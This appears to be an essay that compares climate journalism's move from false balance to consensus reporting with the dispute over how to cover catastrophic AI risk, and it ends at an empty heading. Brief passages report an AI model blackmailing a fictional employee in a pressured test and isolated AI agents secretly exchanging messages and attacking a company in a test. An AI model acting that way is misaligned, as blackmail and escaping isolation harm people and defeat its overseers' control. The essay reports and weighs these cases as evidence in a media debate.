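# Climate journalism's move from "scientists are divided" to consensus reporting as a model for AI risk

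## How climate news moved from "scientists are divided" to reporting a consensus

From about 1990 until the mid-2000s, many news stories on climate change, especially in the United States, presented the human role in global warming as a dispute between two camps of scientists. Critics call this false balance, which means giving two views equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. It usually took the form of debate-style coverage, in which a reporter pairs a speaker who supports a scientific claim with one who disputes it. Most large outlets later switched to consensus reporting, which means reporting what the great majority of relevant experts, or an assessment body, has concluded and treating dissent as a minority view. This change is now a reference point in arguments about how journalists should cover the dangers of artificial intelligence.

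### Hansen's testimony and the first coverage

Scientists had warned about carbon dioxide well before 1988, but their warnings got little news coverage. Spencer Weart writes in his history for the American Institute of Physics that when an expert panel issued a report in the early 1980s, the New York Times mentioned it only far down an inside page.

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and heat wave, James Hansen of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies told a Senate committee that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began. He said he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to change the odds of summer heat waves (Hansen, 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). The New York Times reported the testimony on its front page under the headline "Global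 Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate".

Reporters widely quoted Hansen's figure of 99 percent, and many got it slightly wrong. Hansen had calculated that a warming of about 0.4°C above the 1950–1980 average had roughly a 1 percent probability of arising by chance, so he was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He argued separately that greenhouse gases had caused it, because the observed warming matched his climate model in size and, more loosely, in pattern. He told the committee that the pattern was only beginning to emerge. The story that the Associated Press (2018) republished for the thirtieth anniversary gives the 1 percent as the chance that Hansen was wrong to blame man-made gases. Even RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a sympathetic retrospective by climate scientists, applies the 99 percent to the human cause. It concludes that Hansen was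 right to claim detection.

Along with that year's testimony and drought, *Climate change and journalistic norms* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2007) cites a warning from the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and an international conference on the atmosphere in Toronto. That same year, two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments.

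Most early coverage did not present climate science as a debate. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) sampled four leading American newspapers and found that the great majority of relevant stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution to warming. Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* introduced many general readers to the subject, gives the same account in the Columbia Journalism Review essay *The danger of fair and balanced* (2014), saying that reporters talked to scientists and wrote down what they heard.

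### Why reporters turned to balance

By the time the IPCC published its first report in August 1990, two-sided stories had become common. They followed the old rule of balance, which Robert Entman, in a definition Boykoff and Boykoff adopt, describes as presenting the legitimate spokespersons of each side in a significant dispute and giving both roughly equal attention. The rule is sensible in politics, where Ross Gelbspan, an investigative reporter who went on to write about climate sceptics, called it a fundamental check on bias. He thought it went wrong in science, where it seems to require reporters to present competing claims as equally well supported when they aren't.

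Two media scholars, Dunwoody and Peters, argued in 1992 that reporters also often use balance as a substitute for checking whether a claim is valid, because even trained science writers seldom have the time or expertise to check. Gelbspan's experience supports their argument. According to CJR, he had begun work on a book about climate when newspaper readers wrote in and pointed him to the sceptics' writings. He found them persuasive and planned to drop the book, but he had already arranged interviews with climate scientists and felt obliged to keep them, and those interviews changed his mind. A reporter with a story due that evening would not have had time for them.

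Quoting both sides also gave reporters a defense against criticism. Opponents of climate regulation, some of them backed by fossil-fuel money, pressed editors for "balance" and attacked reporters who described the science as settled.

Disputes between scientists also made better news stories than assessment reports did. Boykoff and Boykoff argue that journalists favour drama, personalities and novelty, while scientists talk in probabilities. Two named experts contradicting each other on camera suited what journalists were looking for. By the mid-1990s, new IPCC documents had come to look routine, and the researchers think there would have been even less climate coverage without these disputes.

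Some of the debate came from confusion. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described a case to a House subcommittee in May 1989. According to his account in *Global Warming*, Hansen had never blamed the 1988 drought on the greenhouse effect, but news reports had run the two stories side by side so often that the public and many atmospheric scientists believed he had. Then Kevin Trenberth and colleagues suggested that unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific had helped cause the drought, and many headlines announced that the greenhouse effect was not responsible. Schneider called the result "an artificial debate". Trenberth and Hansen agreed that warming raises the odds of droughts and that nobody can attribute any single drought to it.

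### What the IPCC concluded and what the papers printed

How false the balance was depends on the year. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that human emissions were raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the earth's surface, but not that the effect could already be detected. In its *Policymakers Summary*, it put the past century's warming at 0.3 to 0.6°C, judged that natural variability could account for much of it, and did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Climatologists were just as careful in public. In *Climate Experts Warm Up To Blaming Greenhouse Effect*, a New York Times report from September 1995, Stevens wrote that until then all of them except Hansen had refused to declare that they could see the signature of the greenhouse effect.

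When an NBC reporter said in 1992 that the big question was whether the warming was natural or came from carbon dioxide, he was close to the IPCC's own position. Boykoff and Boykoff date the gap between press and science from 1990, which looks too early on the narrow question of what had caused the warming so far. Some of their examples did depart from the science even then. A Washington Post story of March 1995 quoted a British forecaster who saw no evidence of global warming, five years after the IPCC had estimated its size. But strict consensus reporting in 1988 would have presented Hansen as an outlier, and he turned out to be right.

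The IPCC's position changed in November 1995, when governments meeting in Madrid accepted the finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate. Each later assessment was firmer. According to the IPCC (2007), longer records had produced stronger signals, and researchers had largely resolved some apparent inconsistencies in the temperature data and run many more simulations with a fuller set of natural and human causes. In *IPCC*, a comparison for the website Carbon Brief, McSweeney (2021) sets out the successive statements and the probability scale for the IPCC's terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 and "extremely likely" at least 95.

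Headlines reflected the IPCC's increasingly firm language unevenly. Kerr quoted some dramatic headlines from January 2001 in *Rising Global Temperature, Rising Uncertainty*, a *Science* article published that year. FAIR, an American press watchdog, compared US and British headlines from February 2007. By the time of the sixth assessment, the firmer language was itself being reported as news, in Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021).

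| Year | The IPCC on the human role | In the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "discernible" influence | Stevens reports an important shift in scientific judgment |
| 2001 | "likely" the cause of most recent warming | Washington Post, January 2001, quoted by Kerr: "Scientists Issue Dire Prediction on Warming". Same paper, December 2002, quoted by Boykoff and Boykoff: "Uncertainties Remain on Cause, Effects" |
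| 2007 | "very likely" the cause of most recent warming | New York Times front page, quoted by FAIR: "Science Panel Calls Global Warming 'Unequivocal'" |
| 2013 | "extremely likely" the dominant cause | USA Today pairs its editorial on the IPCC report with an opposing one, as CJR describes |
| 2021 | "unequivocal" | Axios traces how the IPCC's wording grew stronger |

Reporters were able to report a consensus when the news was an IPCC report. In London, The Independent presented the draft of the second assessment as the conclusions of more than 2,000 experts. *Study finds global warming is greater than predicted UN panel*, an Irish Times article on a leaked summary of the third assessment, opened with the statement that leading climate scientists now agreed.

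The gap was widest between reports, when climate was mainly a political story. From 1988 to 2002, slightly more than half of the relevant articles that Boykoff and Boykoff sampled gave the human and natural explanations roughly equal attention. Revkin (2003), in the New York Times article *Politics Reasserts Itself in the Debate Over Climate Change and Its Hazards*, noted that most experts linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, but sorted scientists into those who called for action and those who thought the risks overblown. A 2004 CBS report covered President George W. Bush's doubts first, then a sceptic who put the timing of the warming down to coincidence, and only then the view of the majority of the world's scientists that there was a human influence.

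The shift became visible in the American press around 2006. That year the Washington Post Magazine ran *The Tempest*, a long article on the sceptics (reposted by DeSmog) that described a solidifying consensus and presented the doubters as inhabitants of "a parallel Earth". The old format took time to disappear. In January 2007 the climate scientists Schmidt, Mann and colleagues (2007) objected in *Consensus as the New Heresy* to a New York Times article about a "middle stance" in the climate debate, arguing that the supposed middle was the mainstream. A month later, as FAIR pointed out, the Daily Telegraph told British readers that global warming was "All Our Fault", while the New York Times headline said that the planet was warming but left out who was responsible.

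By 2013 a newspaper could open with the finding and put the dissent further down. *'Extremely likely' that warming man-made*, published by Shine in Shanghai, led with scientists' "extreme confidence" in the human cause before mentioning sceptics, who pointed to an apparent slowdown in warming over the previous fifteen years. USA Today still required an opposing view alongside any editorial on a controversial topic, and that autumn it gave the space to the head of the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank with fossil-fuel funding.

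In September 2025, the New York Times ran the headline "Scientists Denounce Trump Administration's Climate Report", which Bradley (2025), in *New York Times on Climate*, cited as typical of a newspaper he considers alarmist. The headline describes a dispute between scientists and a government, whereas coverage in the 1990s presented scientists as disagreeing with each other. One headline can't show how the press as a whole behaves.

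### Cause, severity and response

"The climate consensus" is an imprecise phrase. Whether people are causing the warming, how bad it will get and what to do about it are separate questions, and the IPCC's term "unequivocal" applies only to the first.

Experts give ranges for how severe climate change will be. The standard measure is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. McSweeney reports that the IPCC's likely range narrowed from 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C. Even the narrower range allows for very different futures, and uncertainty about future emissions widens the possibilities further. Confidence can also fall. In 2013 the IPCC thought an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents this century "very unlikely", but in 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that no such collapse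 would come before 2100. A reporter who presented such a forecast as being as certain as the cause of warming would overstate the science, the opposite error to reporting that scientists are divided.

Evidence alone cannot settle the question of what to do about climate change. Schneider told Congress in 1989 that scientists agreed least on whether the existing uncertainties justified an immediate policy response, which he called a value judgment. He favoured acting early as insurance against catastrophic loss, but labelled this his personal opinion. Boykoff and Boykoff took a harder line in 2004. They measured coverage of action separately from coverage of cause and counted balance as bias in both, reasoning that scientists and international agreements had called for prompt, mandatory measures. Three years later, they conceded in a footnote that there was intense debate over exactly what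 should be done, how, and by whom.

Schneider's division is the better guide. A government that knows carbon dioxide traps heat still has to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions and who should pay. The CJR essay, which is critical of the oil companies, accepts that industry has a fair place in the policy debate but objects to using its spokespeople as sources on the science. Journalists can stop seeking out people who deny that humans are warming the planet and still quote both sides of a dispute over a carbon tax.

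Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. People disagree about whether journalists should cover it as they came to cover climate change. Some think journalists should start reporting a consensus now, while others think coverage already gives alarm too much weight. A third group thinks journalists need a different method because AI experts have reached no consensus to report.

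## The view that AI coverage should make the same move now

In *The media reckons with AGI*, a short essay for Nieman Lab in December 2024, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that he feared the press was making the same mistake with AI that it had made after James Hansen's Senate testimony. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. He says most journalists scoff at the idea and attribute it to executives trying to attract business. But people at the AI companies said they were sincerely trying to build AGI, and many expected to succeed within two years. Yann LeCun of Meta, long a sceptic, thought it would take a decade or two. Hashim adds that scientists outside the companies, among them Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, agreed.

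Hashim has a stake in this, and his byline discloses most of it. When he wrote the essay he was grants director at Tarbell, a non-profit that pays for AI reporting through fellowships and grants, and he edited Transformer, a publication about AI. According to Transformer, which names Tarbell as its parent organisation, he had been a journalist at the Economist and then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that treats AI risk as a priority. So a man who helps to fund AI journalism is asking newsrooms for more of it. His argument still has to stand or fall on its premises, which are roughly these:

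1. Credible scientists, some with no commercial interest, warn that very powerful AI may be close and could do grave harm.
2. With climate change, waiting for certainty was costly.
3. Reporters who dismiss the warning as marketing misinform their readers.
4. Newsrooms should therefore treat it as a serious possibility and cover it heavily.

Hashim asks for much less than consensus reporting. He wants newsrooms to stop calling AGI a marketing stunt, to spend more on covering AI, and to examine what a world with AGI would look like, including how the police and the military would use it and whether governments are doing enough about catastrophic risks. A newspaper could do all of that without telling readers that experts have reached a conclusion. He concedes that people have wrongly thought AGI was imminent before. His publication, Transformer, states in its *Editorial standards and ethics*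 that "deep uncertainty" is the only correct response to the current state of AI. *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025), an interview Daniel Filan released a month after the essay, dealt with limited resources and the gap between what journalists and AI researchers believe.

The Hansen story fits these requests rather well, though not for the reason Hashim gives. Hansen was still an outlier in 1988, so Hashim is wrong to fault the press for ignoring a scientific consensus. Giving a qualified outlier a serious hearing is different from reporting what most experts think, and in Hansen's case it would have worked better. Hashim is also too hard on the first reporters, most of whom did convey the human role in warming.

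### What California took from tobacco and oil

The same history also appears in a more official source. In September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three prominent academics and policy experts for advice on governing the technology. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), draws on past cases in which companies knew more about a danger than the public did.

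By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets. In the oil industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, but the company kept calling such projections speculative.

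Bommasani and colleagues compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies because of the imbalance of information, but don't accuse them of the same conduct. AI developers know the most about their own models and have a financial interest in what outsiders believe about them. On a 2024 transparency index, leading developers scored an average of 31 percent for what they disclosed about reducing risks. Bommasani and colleagues note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, and say that only time will show whether the companies do what they promised. Some people who commented on the draft thought even this comparison unfair, because AI developers disclose more voluntarily than tobacco or oil companies ever did.

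They propose public disclosure, independent checks on companies' safety claims and protection for whistleblowers. They want these steps soon, even where nobody can yet show a definite causal link to harm, because chances to set rules early do not last. The authors argue that inaction now will be extremely harmful if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but are "uncertain if they will be".

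The report advises lawmakers and endorses no particular bill. It is relevant to journalism mainly because Bommasani and colleagues favour making the disclosures public, partly on the grounds that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot a technology's harms. That supports Hashim's call for scrutiny. It gives less support to heavier coverage alone, since a reporter who can't see a company's test results can only decide whether to believe its press release.

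### Denial, proportion and uncertainty

The comparison is older than Hashim's essay. Bill McKibben, who wrote *The End of Nature*, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and said that the failure to heed climate warnings 35 years earlier was a reason to think this one through. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier, quotes him and presents his involvement as a reason for distrust.

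By 2026 several writers were comparing dismissal of AI with climate denial. One was Dan Kagan-Kans, in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for Transformer, which Hashim edits. Climate sceptics used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. This is true, but it sounds reassuring only to people who don't know how the molecule absorbs infrared radiation. Kagan-Kans thinks "AI just predicts the next word" works in the same way. People take a more or less correct description of a mechanism as proof that nothing important can come of it.

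The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, a video essay from around June 2026, compares AI's critics to climate deniers, who retreated from one claim to the next. Climate deniers said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad. AI's critics said that it could only mimic, then that no serious business would use it, then that the boom was a bubble. "The deniers are us," he tells his fellow progressives. He blames journalists for much of this, and complains that when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, the news wasn't on the front page of a major news site that day. The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes similar complaints about mainstream outlets in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, though he doesn't compare AI to climate and grants that the New York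 Times and NPR have run some smart assessments.

These writers have the stronger case about what AI can do. Kagan-Kans quotes the magazine n+1 predicting in the autumn of 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before three much stronger models came out. Bregman's list includes a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and AI writing more than 90 percent of the code inside leading laboratories. He also cites the research group METR, which measures how long a skilled person would need for the longest coding task that AI can complete. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Hashim is right that a reporter who still treats advanced AI as a sales pitch is misinforming readers.

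But the claim that AI is dangerous is separate from the claim that it is capable, and a critic who was wrong about capabilities may still be right to doubt the danger, because very capable systems could turn out to be controllable. Bregman thinks the risks are grave but rejects a moratorium because he thinks construction would move to autocracies. Even people who accept the warning can disagree about the response, as they do with climate.

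Kagan-Kans acknowledges why people distrust the messengers. The technology industry spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, and its executives now say their product might destroy the world while they continue to build it. Writers who want more alarm disagree about whether commercial incentives favor alarm or reassurance. Bregman accepts that frightening stories help to sell models and raise valuations, but answers that independent academics have been bringing their forecasts forward too. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, argues instead that AI's builders have every commercial reason to be reassuring but can't manage it. Both may be true of different companies at different times. Editors would do better to look for evidence from people with no commercial interest in AI.

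The Spectator columnist asks for "proportion" and says AI should get at least as much space as newspapers give to a three-week heatwave. AI leaders and researchers put the probability of catastrophe at between about one in twenty and one in four, and no climatologist has ever put the chance of human extinction by 2040 at one in four. The columnist shrewdly argues that AI gets less coverage because climate offers villains, penance and small jobs that readers can do at home, such as insulating a loft, while no such job would protect them against superintelligence.

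The supposed shortfall in AI coverage is harder to find. Felix Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that about 10 percent of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2 percent for climate change. The columnist's own tally covered one weekend and was admittedly unscientific. Simon counted a story about a bank's chatbot the same as one about losing control of AI, so his figures can't show whether the dangers get enough coverage, but they do show that editors haven't ignored AI. The public has noticed AI too. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, cites polling in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in September 2025. If coverage is late, it is late on particular questions about AI rather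 than on AI as a whole.

Stéphane Chatonsky, an investor in Australian AI companies, draws the comparison most carefully in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026). He calls climate change the stronger known risk, with evidence from thermometers, satellites and decades of mature science. In his account, loss of control over AI is less certain and its mechanism is contested, but it could come sooner and be harder to reverse. He wants the world to treat climate as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a bet on prevention. He also asks for a UN scientific body modelled on the IPCC, apparently unaware that the UN already had an AI panel. His two labels would help a newsroom take both dangers seriously without describing them in the same terms.

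### What delay cost

The argument from delay doesn't depend on the warning being probably true. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate it with the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government. The review estimated that inaction would cost 5 percent of GDP a year in the long run, and up to 20 percent with wider damage included, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent a year.

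Suppose a government could spend 1 percent of GDP to prevent all the losses from a danger that might not be real. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the cost of acting. If the loss would be 5 percent of GDP, the danger has to be more than 20 percent likely. If the loss would be 20 percent of GDP, the danger has to be more than 5 percent likely. The threshold for a newspaper is lower still, because coverage does much less harm than cutting emissions if the danger isn't real. The newspaper would waste some reporters' time, frighten some readers needlessly and lose some credibility.

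However, the loss in this calculation should include only what earlier and better coverage would have prevented. Hashim says that the press's failure undoubtedly made the public and politicians take climate less seriously, but he offers no evidence of how much. *Merchants of Certainty*, an Asterisk essay on climate advocacy, supports the case against him. It points out that climate change was front-page news by the time of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and that most people surveyed accepted the mainstream science then, as they do now, but were not willing to pay much to act on it. Fossil fuels supplied about 90 percent of the world's energy in 1990 and still supply 87 percent, and the essay argues that the scale of this dependence held back action far more than doubt did. False balance may still have made a small difference, especially in the United States, but the essay makes it hard to believe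 that the world would have cut its emissions in time if reporters had listened to Hansen.

Another problem is that if the possible loss is everyone alive, almost any probability above zero justifies front-page coverage. The same reasoning applies to every story about the end of the world, so someone still has to judge how likely the danger is.

### True warnings and false ones

Hashim chose climate change because the warning came true. The California cases also concern real hazards. Smoking killed people, the internet was insecure, and the report's shorter examples cover seat belts, building codes and pesticides. Some commenters complained that the cases described policy successes and left out failures. None of the cases involves a warning that proved false, so they can show the harm of ignoring a true warning but not how often such warnings are true.

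A fair sample of past predictions should include Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun food. Mounk cites him to mock people who assume that AI will affect jobs as the steam engine did, but Malthus was also a serious thinker who predicted a disaster that didn't arrive. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The sample should also include the failed AGI forecasts that Hashim mentions and some failed climate forecasts. The Dossier emphasizes predictions whose dates have passed, such as an ice-free Arctic. Asterisk cites a 2018 Guardian headline that gave the world twelve years to limit "climate change catastrophe", when the IPCC had only estimated how long was left to hold warming to 1.5°C.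 *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate communicator in August 2026, says that this target had turned into an imaginary cliff edge and that AI safety advocates were making the same mistake with the date of AGI's arrival.

It is hard to count how often scientists' warnings have been right, because some predicted harms don't happen precisely because people act on the warning. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the worst of the predicted damage never happened. Neither Hashim nor Bregman attempts a count. Without one, the fact that scientists were right about climate is only weak evidence that the next group of worried scientists will be right.

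Journalists could avoid the problem by ignoring forecasts. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the technology writer Charlie Warzel says that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now and leave future hypotheticals alone. Under that rule, newspapers in 1990 would have had little to print about global warming, because the IPCC was sure that warming was coming but not yet sure that it could be detected.

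It makes more sense to judge a warning by what supports it. Hansen's rested on nineteenth-century physics, a record of rising carbon dioxide from the 1950s onwards and a model that other scientists could check against measured temperatures. The claim that AI is becoming very powerful meets a similar standard, because METR and others measure AI's capabilities. The claim that people could lose control of AI has less support. Chatonsky notes that nobody has a reliable method for checking whether a highly capable system shares its makers' intentions, and Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think societal-scale harm is decades away while others think it could come within months.

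Some of the evidence now comes from real events. In July 2026, as the Spectator columnist recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Others replied, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, that this was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. Readers need both facts, because the attack did happen, but the missing safeguards limit what it can show about AI systems in ordinary use.

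## The view that AI coverage already gives alarm too much weight

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, agrees that media coverage of AI has a false balance problem, but thinks it favours the people giving the warnings. She made the case in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary that Techdirt published in April. Other critics complain that talk of extinction helps AI companies and takes attention away from harm AI already does. People often combine the two complaints, but answering one doesn't answer the other.

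### The dispute over "The AI Doc"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes him talking first to people who expect catastrophe, then to people who expect AI to make life wonderful, then to people who might help him steer between those extremes, and finally to the heads of the AI companies.

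Weiss-Blatt objects to putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She thinks this only looks balanced. Her definition of false balance is close to the one used by critics of climate coverage, and it applies easily to AI. In the 1990s, climate programmes gave half their time to a poorly supported speaker who said there was no danger. In her view, AI programmes make the same mistake when they give half their time to someone who says that everyone will die.

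Whether Weiss-Blatt is right depends on who counts as an expert. She sets out no formal test, but her review implies that experts should have academic standing, give evidence for their claims, and be open about their funding and past positions.

Weiss-Blatt's example is loaded on the question of standing. Fan fiction is an odd way to introduce Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The film also features Yoshua Bengio, whom Weiss-Blatt never mentions. A review in The Voice SF lists him as a joint winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He shared it with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and of the three only LeCun dismisses the danger. Allocating airtime by academic standing would therefore still include some of the people who warn of extinction.

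Her definition also requires the evidence to be overwhelmingly on one side, and she doesn't show that it is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their answers don't prove that the danger is real, but they make it hard to treat everyone who raises it as a crank.

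Weiss-Blatt does better on evidence. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish, who studies AI risks at Palisade Research, says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result. Viewers should have heard that. On present harms, the journalist Karen Hao warns in the film that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

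Not all of Weiss-Blatt's corrections work. Connor Leahy, another interviewee who fears extinction, says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She calls this false because consumer protection, privacy, employment and other laws already cover AI. Readers commenting below the review pointed out that most of those laws also cover sandwich shops, which have to obey food-safety rules as well.

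She also wants audiences to know who funds the interviewees and what they have said elsewhere, such as Yudkowsky's argument that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In an earlier Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for that person's work. She adds that reporters needn't denounce every warning, only place it in the network that produced it. These are good questions, but reporters can't tell from the answers whether a warning is sound. A scientist with a grant from a worried donor may be right. Yudkowsky's view of airstrikes follows from how large he thinks the danger is, so anyone who wants to refute him has to address his reasons for thinking it is that large.

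Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who appears in the film, dislikes it for reasons nearly opposite to Weiss-Blatt's. Weiss-Blatt ends her review worrying that China is racing ahead while Western film-makers give a platform to people who want to stop AI. Bender thinks the optimists and the pessimists are both promoting imaginary technology, and that Roher let them do it without checking facts. Dividing the time more fairly between the two camps wouldn't satisfy her, because both assume that enormously powerful machines are coming.

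### Who gains from a warning

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, as did Bill McKibben. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) quotes Bender's reply on Twitter. She wrote that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems, everyone should do as Scooby-Doo does and pull off the mask.

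Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour takes up the idea in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that a machine able to destroy everyone also looks worth a huge investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same point by joking that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your work emails.

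The marketing argument differs from the false-balance charge. Weiss-Blatt says that the prediction of extinction lacks evidence, so better evidence would answer her. The marketing argument is that somebody profits when people believe the prediction, which could be so even if the prediction were true. Serazio says outright that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering. Seymour thinks the extinction story is a fantasy, but doesn't doubt that the insiders who tell it are sincere. The two complaints also have different implications for editors. A claim without evidence should get less space, while one that benefits somebody can have as much space as its evidence deserves, provided that readers learn who benefits.

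### Tobacco's doubt and AI's alarm

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies with older industries in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). According to Kayser-Bril, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and chose to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings on smoking directly. "More research is needed" became the standard reply of one industry after another. Experts for Meta and YouTube still relied on it in court in March 2026, when the companies were accused of designing addictive products.

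AI executives do the reverse and say that their own product could end civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played them down. But Kayser-Bril thinks both tactics serve to delay regulation. The tobacco companies made a present harm look uncertain, while the AI companies make present harms look small beside a future one and portray themselves as the only people able to control it.

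He dates the change to 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were talking about discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

If Kayser-Bril is right, reporters who learned from climate change to distrust an industry's doubts should now distrust an industry's alarm as well. But his evidence is mostly about timing. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and would have changed politicians' worries regardless of what executives said. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, similarly attributes the investment to ChatGPT and the increased worry to the faster development that followed. Shortly before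 signing the 2023 statement, OpenAI's Sam Altman had also pleaded with Congress to regulate AI, which is strange if he wanted to escape regulation. Alexander reports that the most popular version of the theory explains this as an attempt to get strict rules that only a few large companies could meet. That is hard to reconcile with Kayser-Bril's explanation, in which the companies wanted to keep the rules voluntary.

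### "Doom trolling"

In his June 2026 essay *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report that warns its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and says Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same that month with a report on AI systems that improve themselves. He calls this "doom trolling" and argues that if the companies believe their products could devastate the world, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

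The companies answer that if careful developers stop, reckless ones will build the technology anyway. Newport ridicules this argument with a joke about less cautious carmakers, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. Fewer trucks catch fire when Ford stops selling dangerous ones, but the danger from AI may be as great as before if one company stops and its rivals carry on. Outsiders still have good reason to be suspicious of the argument, because it is very convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

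Newport's remedy is harder to defend. He wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, explaining the benefits of their tools and affirming that they do not intend to cause existential damage. A reader commenting on the essay pointed to the fossil-fuel companies, which hid what they knew. A company that fears its own product and sells it anyway does less harm by admitting the fear than by keeping quiet.

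### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The marketing argument can't account for everyone who gives the warning. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk, according to Fortune (2026), and has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander adds that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Weiss-Blatt's own research supports Alexander, because in her account the companies took the idea from outsiders. She traces the fear of AI to two movements, rationalism and effective altruism, and quotes a prominent rationalist boasting that their ideas heavily influenced the leaders of most of the big AI companies.

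A warning also doesn't become false because a company finds it useful. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page supporting a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that executives' motives have no bearing on the way smart machines would behave. This is correct, but reporters can't ignore motives. It hardly matters who gave a warning if it comes with an experiment that other people can repeat, but if an employee offers only a percentage, readers have to rely on the employee's judgement, and it matters a good deal whether the employee owns shares.

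The same test applies to people who play down the danger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and three co-authors wrote one of the best-argued essays against making extinction risk a priority.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

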